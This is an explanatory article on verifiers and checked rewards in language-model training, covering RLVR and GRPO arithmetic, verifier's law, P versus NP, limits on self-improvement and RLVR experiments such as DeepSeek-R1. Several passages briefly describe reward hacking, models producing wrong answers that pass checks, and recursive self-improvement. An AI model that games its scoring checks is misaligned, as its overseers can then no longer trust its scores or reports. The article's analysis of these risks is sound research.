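# Verifiers and external feedback as a source of AI capability gains

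## What a verifier is and what is claimed for it

In artificial intelligence, a verifier is anything that scores or accepts a proposed answer, other than the step that produced it. It can be a program, an experiment, a person or another AI model. Verifiers have become a central topic because many of the largest AI gains of 2025 and 2026 came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Several researchers think that easy checking explains these gains, and some expect it to determine which tasks AI masters next.

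### How a language model is made

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the simple units of a large network affect one another. A learning algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes on examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains.

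Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives the first three words and its score depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". Pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, so a lower loss means better prediction. Nobody has to grade the predictions because the passage already contains the word the writer used, though what the writer said may be false.

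Everything after this stage is called post-training. In one part, the model imitates good examples. In another, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two small examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts the result in a box, and a program extracts the boxed number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model is asked to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and a program runs the code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, expecting 0, 1 and 55.

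How a score turns into a change in the weights is easiest to see in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on one of the first models to use this training successfully. DeepSeek drew sixteen answers to each question and converted each answer's reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean of the sixteen rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the sixteen rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen are right. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, limiting the size of each step. If all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and Lambert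 notes that such training seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate, and its average score on a 2024 mathematics competition, the AIME, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Kinds of verifier

A verifier can err by passing a wrong answer (false acceptance) or failing a right one (false rejection). An answer is right if it agrees with the ground truth, the fact or outcome that finally settles the matter. The costs and delays below are rough orders of magnitude and vary a good deal within each row.

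| Verifier | What it does | Cost per check | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares a final answer with a stored one | Almost nothing, once someone has solved the problem | Under a second | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form; accepts a lucky guess |
| Unit tests | Run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs | Low, once someone has written the tests | Seconds to minutes | Accept a program that fails on inputs nobody tried |
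| Proof checker, such as Lean | Confirms every step of a proof in a formal language | Low, though putting a problem into that language can take long work | Seconds to minutes, more for huge proofs | Almost none in the logic; the formal statement may not match what its author meant |
| Simulator or game | Plays out a design or a move under programmed rules | Almost nothing for a board game, heavy computing for complex physics | Milliseconds to days | Almost none in a game; a simulator can depart from reality |
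| Physical experiment | Tries the answer in the world | High: materials, equipment, staff | Hours to years | Chance variation and faulty measurement |
| Human grader | Reads and judges, often with a rubric (a list of criteria) | High: a skilled person's time | Minutes to days | Graders disagree, and fluent wrong answers can persuade them |
| Model judge | A language model reads and scores the answer | Low: one more run of a model | Seconds | Favours answers for their position, length or authorship |

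Real projects mix these. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes four verifiers: exact text matching for one set of trivia-like questions, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the execution of code against tests, and a small language model that answers YES or NO. That model received the correct answer along with the question, so it only had to compare the response with the correct answer, much like a more lenient answer key. Most of the worry about model judges concerns those that don't have the correct answer and must rely on their own knowledge.

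The biases in the table's last row come from earlier research reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). That research found that model judges agree well with human preferences overall, but still favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judges wrote them. Shuffling the order of the answers can reduce position bias. When DeepSeek needed a model to compare pairs of answers for helpfulness, it ran each comparison four times with the order shuffled and averaged the results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make the acceptance of a wrong answer more likely when the judges share a blind spot. If each judge has a 60% chance of passing a particular wrong answer, a majority of three passes it about 65% of the time, and a larger panel passes it even more often.

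The same work finds that stronger models more often produce wrong answers that pass fixed checks. An error rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for a stronger one, even if the verifier is unchanged. Training adds to the problem because it rewards whatever scores well, including reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. For this reason, DeepSeek used answer keys and tests for reasoning problems instead of learned scoring models. It used learned scores for general helpfulness, where no answer key exists, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

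### Training signal, or check at the time of use

A verifier can be used during training, when its scores change the model's weights, or after training, when the weights stay fixed and it acts on the model's answers. After training, it can filter answers (the model writes a hundred programs, and one that passes the tests is kept) or provide feedback (the model receives the error message and tries again). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that models asked to correct themselves do so unreliably without outside information.

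Not every verifier can be used both to train a model and to filter its answers. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that anyone can check as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with its tests, from problems that belong to a set with privileged information, such as competition questions with known answers. An answer key is excellent for training but nearly useless afterwards, because someone who already has the answer doesn't need to ask the model. Training on a key helps only if the improvement carries over to questions outside it. Lambert reports that it carries over to new questions and some new subjects. Filtering doesn't depend on this carry-over, but it needs a working check for the specific problem being solved.

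A mistake also has wider effects in training than in filtering. If a filter accepts a wrong answer, one user receives it, but if a training check accepts one, the algorithm makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind wherever it is used.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay of July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned these observations into a prediction. The easier a task is to verify, Wei argues, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both "possible to solve and easy to verify". Five properties make a task verifiable in Wei's sense:

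1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond right and wrong.

A finished sudoku does well on nearly all of these properties. Solving one means trying many candidates, but a program can confirm the result by checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and nobody will dispute the verdict. Most of the facts in an essay are also objectively true or false, but checking them all can take longer than writing the essay. Wei's invented diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", does worse. It takes a moment to propose, but testing it takes years and a great many people, whose health also varies for reasons unrelated to the diet.

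Speed and scale matter because training can require millions of checks. DeepSeek's first training run scored 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. A human grader who spent one minute on each would need almost 89,000 hours. Wei explains the law in a similar way, saying that a network learns most when it can take many steps, each with plenty of signal.

The fifth property matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Factoring a large number has the first four properties in full, since anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. But a wrong guess usually gives no hint of how close it was, so a learner has little to build on. Wei replies that one can average right-or-wrong scores over many examples. That works for most benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), but not when every attempt fails.

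This is a loose law, because it has no unit of verifiability and almost any failure can be explained afterwards by saying that the task was not "possible to solve". Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones of the past ten years have the first four properties. But Wei also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. So the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, and it would look much the same if AI were improving at everything.

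Preparation can also make a task easier to check. Once someone has solved a competition problem and written down the answer, every later check is trivial. Once someone has written thorough tests for a programming exercise, others can check solutions without reading the code. This work is done once and can then be used for millions of checks. Preparation may help only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei notes that a list of famous players is useful, though a correct answer may well be missing from it. In other cases preparation helps a great deal. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, can run indefinitely against one well-built scoring program.

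A task can look uncheckable because the models attempting it are too weak. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task attempted by 12 models from a three-year span. The earliest attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade.

### Three claims

People who credit verifiers with AI's recent progress tend to run together three claims, which need different evidence.

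One claim is that automatic checks drive capability gains. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that models stayed about the same size during 2025, companies used far more computing power for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most of the year's progress came from RLVR. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this, finding that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. But post-training includes much besides automatic checks, so this finding doesn't show how much the checks contributed. The main rival explanation is better pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a vast body of text. Both explanations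 can be partly right. Raschka thinks of pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as giving it access to that knowledge, in which case the dispute is about how much each contributes. The best way to measure the verifier's contribution is to run experiments that start from one pretrained model and vary only the checking.

A further claim is that checks requiring little time and compute make self-improvement easier. The modest form of this claim is hard to deny. A model that can tell its good attempts from its bad ones can learn from its own work without new human examples, and a model is often better at judging answers than at producing them (the generation-verification gap). The ambitious form is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system makes lasting changes that also improve its ability to make further ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects this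 soon, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research resembles the well-scoped mathematics at which AI now excels, because laboratories care mainly whether a new recipe works in practice, and a trial can show that. But a trial can take far longer than a check that runs in a few seconds. The final training run for one open model, Olmo 3.1 Think, took nearly four weeks on 220 processors, according to Lambert. Small trials need far less compute, but how noisy they are as verifiers depends on how well their results predict those of large ones. Success at training on sums with known answers is weak evidence about whether this loop will work.

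The remaining claim is that models hallucinate often because their statements are hard to check. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Wei's essay example suggests that if an invented detail takes a second to write and an hour to disprove, graders in training and readers will catch few such details. But many factual questions have short answers that can be stored in a key, which makes them as easy to score in training as a sum, though the user who asks one has no key. If models still invent answers to these questions, the difficulty of checking in training cannot be the whole cause. An explanation must also cover what the model could check for itself when it answers, and whether its graders gave any credit for abstention (saying that it did not know).

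## Why checking can be easier than producing

Verifier's law is based on the idea that many answers are easier to check than to find. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea for some problems, but it is false for others. A language model may also check an answer badly even when a short program would check it perfectly.

### P versus NP

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trial means dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until a prime divides it evenly, which first happens at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical time.

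Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in a polynomial number of steps. For example, deciding whether a Sudoku puzzle of any size has a solution is in NP, because a correctly filled grid proves that it does. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

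The definition of NP requires short, easily checked proofs only for "yes" answers, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. A completed grid proves that a large sudoku is solvable, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every unsolvable one.

### When checking is harder

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that people infer too much from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore supports the modest claim that when checking an answer is easy, it is often easier than finding one.

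Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop only if it finds one. Deciding whether that program stops means deciding whether those axioms are consistent.

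Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replies that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible answer. If you ask for a program that stops and receive the search for a contradiction, you can send it back and ask for a clearer one. You can also ask for evidence. If the producer claims that the program stops within a million steps, you can check by running it for that long. (This doesn't put the halting problem in NP, since a short program can run for an enormous number of steps before it stops.) Evidence helps with other apparent counterexamples too. A product of two large primes is easy to make but hard to recognise unless its maker also provides the primes.

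In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalise a related common belief, that finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements someone has supplied. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result on what no algorithm can decide about programs, for both tasks, so some checks remain impossible even when the statement is supplied.

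Wentworth replies that the danger is answers that look clear but are wrong, particularly if the producer is searching for whatever will pass the check. Checking that a program has no security hole means ruling out every possible attack. Reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Christiano responds that a second party can look for the hole, and that a specific claim ("this input crashes the program") is usually easy to confirm. This works only if the second party finds the hole.

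Rejecting unclear answers is a good policy when the producer can choose among many answers and the checker can recognise an unclear one. It helps less when the thing being checked is already fixed, as when someone must decide whether an existing piece of software is safe.

### The generation-verification gap

Complexity theory compares the best possible algorithms. To predict whether a language model can learn from its own judgments, one needs to know how well that model judges the answers it actually produces. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity for this:

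gap = average score of the answers after reweighting − average score before

Here the score comes from the ground truth, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reweighting means counting answers more heavily if the verifier rates them highly. The simplest way to do this is to keep answers rated above a threshold and drop the rest.

In one example, a model writes five answers to a problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. Three answers give the correct $10, so the model's accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts three of the five answers, two right and one wrong, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%. The gap between the two accuracies is 6.7 percentage points. The verifier raised accuracy even though it made two mistakes in five judgments, one false acceptance and one false rejection. The gap is positive whenever the weights the verifier gives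 the answers are positively correlated with their true scores.

The generator and verifier can be different models or the same one. If they are the same, the gap measures how much the model could gain by filtering its own answers. That gain can be zero even on problems where checking is, in theory, much easier than solving. Song and colleagues found that most models gained little or nothing from judging their own 4-by-4 sudoku grids. They also found that the gap was close to zero for every model on trivia questions. A model that judges other people's answers well can still gain nothing from filtering its own if it gives the same answer every time or can't recognise the kind of mistakes it makes.

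### Why self-improvement levels off

In the simplest form of self-improvement, a model writes many answers, judges them, and trains on the ones it accepted. If the training works perfectly, the new model's answers are as accurate as the old model's accepted ones, so accuracy rises by the gap between the old model's accepted answers and all its answers. But the new model mostly gives answers that it rates highly, so filtering them by its own ratings removes little, and the next gap is smaller.

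Song and colleagues observed this in Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school math problems. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, rose for small k but fell for large k. The models had become more consistent, and on some questions they had settled on a wrong answer. Filtering with an answer key eliminated the loss at large k, but filtering with a model about ten times larger did not, because that model also accepted some of the wrong answers.

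*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how a model could gain from its own judgments even if they contain nothing it didn't already have, a process it calls sharpening. On this account, a model has knowledge that is hard to extract because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the more likely first word, A, therefore misses the most likely complete answer.

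Scoring a complete answer is easy because it only requires multiplying the probabilities of its words. Finding the highest-scoring answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Self-training does some of this search in advance and stores the result in the weights. Huang and colleagues prove that training on filtered answers works if the original model already gives good answers enough probability, a condition called coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can partly relax this condition. The account also assumes that the answers a model scores highly tend to be right. Where a model is confidently wrong, self-training makes the error more frequent.

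Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the levelling off with two equations. They write U for the model's uncertainty about an answer, so lower is better. The solver's uncertainty, Us, comes from a single answer, and the verifier's, Uv, from the best of several answers as the model itself judges them. With G = Us − Uv for the gap and t for training time, they assume:

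dUs/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUv/dt = −β(kG − b)

The gap drives both kinds of improvement, and α is larger than β because answering improves faster than judging. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), so the gap decays exponentially towards b/k. Progress stops there, which may be before the gap reaches zero. In total, the solver improves by α/(α − β) times the amount the gap closes. If judging doesn't improve, the solver's improvement equals the amount the gap closes. If judging improves half as fast as answering, the solver's improvement is twice that amount, because judging also improves while the solver is catching up.

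The curves fit well for Phi-4-mini, a small model whose accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 30% to 45% during the process. This fit gives the equations only limited support, because many processes that level off resemble an exponential with freely chosen constants. Sun and colleagues also offer the equations as a description and don't derive them from how networks learn. Uncertainty is a risky measure of ability, since it also falls when a model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

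### What an outside check adds

The usual argument for a ceiling on self-improvement uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a model learns about the world only through its training data, no amount of processing can give it more information about the world than the data contained. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to a model that trains on its own output. Without fresh data, feedback from an environment or a fixed independent verifier, such a model can't systematically gain information about its subject.

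*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that, despite the theorem, extra computation can still improve a system's access to information it already has, as happens in sharpening, and that observation and independent verification can bring in new information. An outside check such as an experiment or an answer key may therefore supply a fact the model lacked. A proof checker supplies no facts about the world, but it helps by carrying out a long calculation without slips, which the model may be unable to do even if it knows every rule.

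A model's own score has a further limit when the evidence it sees looks much the same for good and bad answers. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a bound for an AI system that decides whether to keep a change to itself:

false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

D is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observable event under good and bad changes. If no event is more than 20 percentage points more likely in one case than in the other, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. Thinking harder about the same evidence can't lower that minimum, but a new test can if its result depends on whether the change was good.

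In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They compared training on the model's own judgments of its answers with training on an answer key. One round raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7% with the model's own judgments and to 46.6% with the key. A second round, starting from the self-trained model, reached 43.3% at best with its own judgments and 53.2% with the key. The gain from self-judgment was therefore about three-fifths of the gain from the key in the first round and about a fifth in the second.

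In the same work, however, a model three times larger reached 52.8% by criticising and revising its answers before training on them, against 53.6% with the answer key. The key adds little if a model can judge its answers nearly as well without it.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as self-improving even if it uses outside verifiers, as long as the loop runs without people. The ceilings above don't apply to every system that fits this definition, but an outside verifier can impose its own ceiling. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple statistical model that repeatedly retrains on its own output after a verifier filters it. The filter can prevent the decline that unfiltered retraining causes, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's own estimate.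 If that estimate is inaccurate, early gains level off or reverse.

An outside check also doesn't guarantee steady progress. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) covers a task where checking took almost no effort. The average gain in pass@8 still fell from 7.2 in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easier questions, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on harder ones. Progress slowed in all four independent training runs.

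Some external checks return more than whether a candidate passed. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of repairing small logic programs, using plain search procedures and no neural network. One procedure learned only that a candidate had failed. The other also received an input on which it had failed, and skipped later candidates that would fail on the same input. With 2,187 possible targets, the first needed 1,094 calls to the verifier on average and the second about 10. The second still had to compare candidates with its stored failures, so its total work fell by less than its verifier calls did. The feedback also did not make more targets reachable. When the rules let the procedures edit only some parts of a program, 81 targets were reachable with or without it.

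### How false acceptances limit repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A perfect verifier can pick out a correct answer whenever there is one, so with 20 attempts the model and verifier together solve the problem about 88% of the time.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It then accepts 90 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts produces more accepted answers, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

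If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, then on average only 10 of the 1,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 49.5 of the 990 wrong answers, so only about 15% of accepted answers are right, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed.

In general, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

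chance that an accepted answer is right = tp ÷ [tp + f(1 − p)]

Bayes' theorem applies to any kind of checking. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) uses it for reports of software flaws: if 1% of reports are true and a checker accepts 90% of true reports and 1% of false ones, about 48% of accepted reports are true.

The chance of ending up with a right answer after n attempts also depends on whether the verifier accepts anything at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the full formula for a user who picks at random among the accepted answers. With s = tp + f(1 − p) for the chance that an attempt is accepted, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* multiplies two factors:

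chance of success = (tp ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with the imperfect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 88% | 63% |
| 10% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 11% |
| 1% | 200 | 87% | 15% |

The error rate a verifier can have shrinks roughly in proportion to the model's chance of success. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 18 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 5.5. Being 90% sure of an accepted answer requires odds of 9 to 1. If the model has a 10% chance of success per attempt, the multiplier must be 81, so the verifier can accept at most 1.1% of wrong answers. If the chance is 1%, the multiplier must be 891 and the limit is 0.1%. *NOVA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scientific discovery, where keeping false results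 out takes more checking effort as new discoveries become rare.

False rejections are less harmful if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives proof checkers as an example, since the model can try again if the checker rejects a good proof. False rejections do more harm when the verifier accepts some wrong answers, because they lower the multiplier. If the verifier above accepted only 45% of right answers, an accepted answer would be right half the time. But rejecting many right answers can be worthwhile if it excludes more wrong ones. A stricter verifier that accepts 45% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones has a multiplier of 90, and its accepted answers are right 91% of the time. This arithmetic supports Christiano's advice to send unclear answers back.

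### Where the assumptions fail

Attempts at the same problem often fail for the same reason. On one mathematics test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts are correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a right answer 96% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

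The number of attempts can matter after all, because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems tend to yield an accepted answer early, so answers accepted only after many attempts come mostly from hard problems, where false acceptances are more common. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on programming exercises, applying a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty, and it could be zero for weak models.

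Lu proves that if independent runs of a randomised verifier are each right at least two-thirds of the time, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of runs. But model judges that tend to make the same mistakes are not independent. On another set of mathematics problems in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

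The false-acceptance rate also changes as models get stronger. On one set of programming exercises, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have more false positives, but they measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so the two findings can both hold. Suppose the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests passed every right program. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's, because the weak model makes far more errors even though the tests catch a larger share of them. In this example, retrying until a program passed would raise the weak model's accuracy to at most 88%, still below the 90% that the strong model achieves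 on its first attempt.

Training changes the calculation again because the model's chance of being right on each attempt doesn't stay fixed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes random errors. In its simplified model, accuracy rises towards 100% whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, because right answers then receive more reward on average and become more common. The verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones meets this condition, so it could train a model that starts at 1% accuracy. At first, only 15% of the answers it accepted from that model would be right, but that share would rise as the model improved.

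This result depends on the verifier's errors staying random. If the verifier always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind earns more reward than right answers, which it accepts only 90% of the time, and training will favour it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related risk of training on accepted solutions when a model makes many attempts at hard problems. If the model can't solve a problem at all and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, there is a 96% chance that it will accept at least one of 64 independent attempts, all of which are wrong.

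## Training experiments with automatically checked rewards

In RLVR experiments, researchers can train copies of one pretrained model on the same questions and change only the scoring. If a copy trained with random scores improves as much as one trained with correct scores, the checks did not cause the gain.

### How one update works

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind *DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a program scores each 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Each answer's weight in this update, called its advantage, depends only on whether the answer is right and on the share of right answers in the group. Two right answers out of eight therefore give the same advantages as four out of sixteen, +1.73 for each right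 answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages. Among eight answers, a single right one gets +2.65 and a single wrong one gets −2.65. The advantage applies to every word of an answer, so rewarding a right answer also makes any mistakes in its intermediate steps more likely.

The algorithm also uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move the model. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, the limits are 20% down and 40% up. If a word had a 10% probability, the algorithm stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 14%, or down once it reaches 8%. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

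Questions have to match the model's ability, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. At 10% they all fail 43% of the time, and at 50% all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time. At 99% they usually all succeed, so the model again learns little. NVIDIA therefore filtered out questions that its model always or never solved. The useful questions change during training, since a problem that was too hard at the start may be about right later.

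### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published its report in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, trace the term RLVR to an earlier open training recipe, Tülu 3, but credit DeepSeek with popularizing the approach. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with automatically checked rewards alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one. Leading models have since surpassed both scores.

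R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had given it examples of either. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added worked examples and further training stages.

This result shows that a large pretrained model can improve greatly when guided only by automatic scores, but not how much of the improvement depended on those scores being correct. The experiment compared one model before and after training, and other things also changed during that time. For example, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 of the 10,400 steps, and accuracy jumped at that point.

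### New abilities or better odds

A model whose score rises from 16% to 78% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

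To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and B never. The trained model's average pass@1 is 45%, compared with 11% for the base model. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The base models also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained models solved. In contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised the score at every number of attempts.

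*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each at least once in 64 attempts. In this experiment, most of the benefit of a short training run came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

Better odds of a correct answer in a single attempt are still a gain for users. The base model's advantage at 256 attempts helps only those who can pick out the right answer among the 256, so the single-attempt score matters more when users have no verifier.

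### Replies to Yue

One objection is that the training runs were too short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) researchers suspected earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model had really explored. They add that the ProRL researchers found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

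In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 processor-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. When progress stalled, it replaced the reference copy of the model with a more recent version and continued. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains show that long training can keep improving a model, but single-attempt scores can't settle a dispute about what the model could do in hundreds of attempts.

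Wen and colleagues object to pass@k because it counts a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. This is a serious problem on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore used a model to judge the reasoning, and they counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

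They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while attempts with faulty reasoning reach it 20% of the time. The average score is then 0.41, so correct reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.0 and faulty reasoning about −0.4. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common even though the verifier checks only the answer. But the 20% of faulty attempts that reach the right answer also receive a positive advantage, and Wen and colleagues found that many responses with right answers still contained flawed reasoning after 180 training steps.

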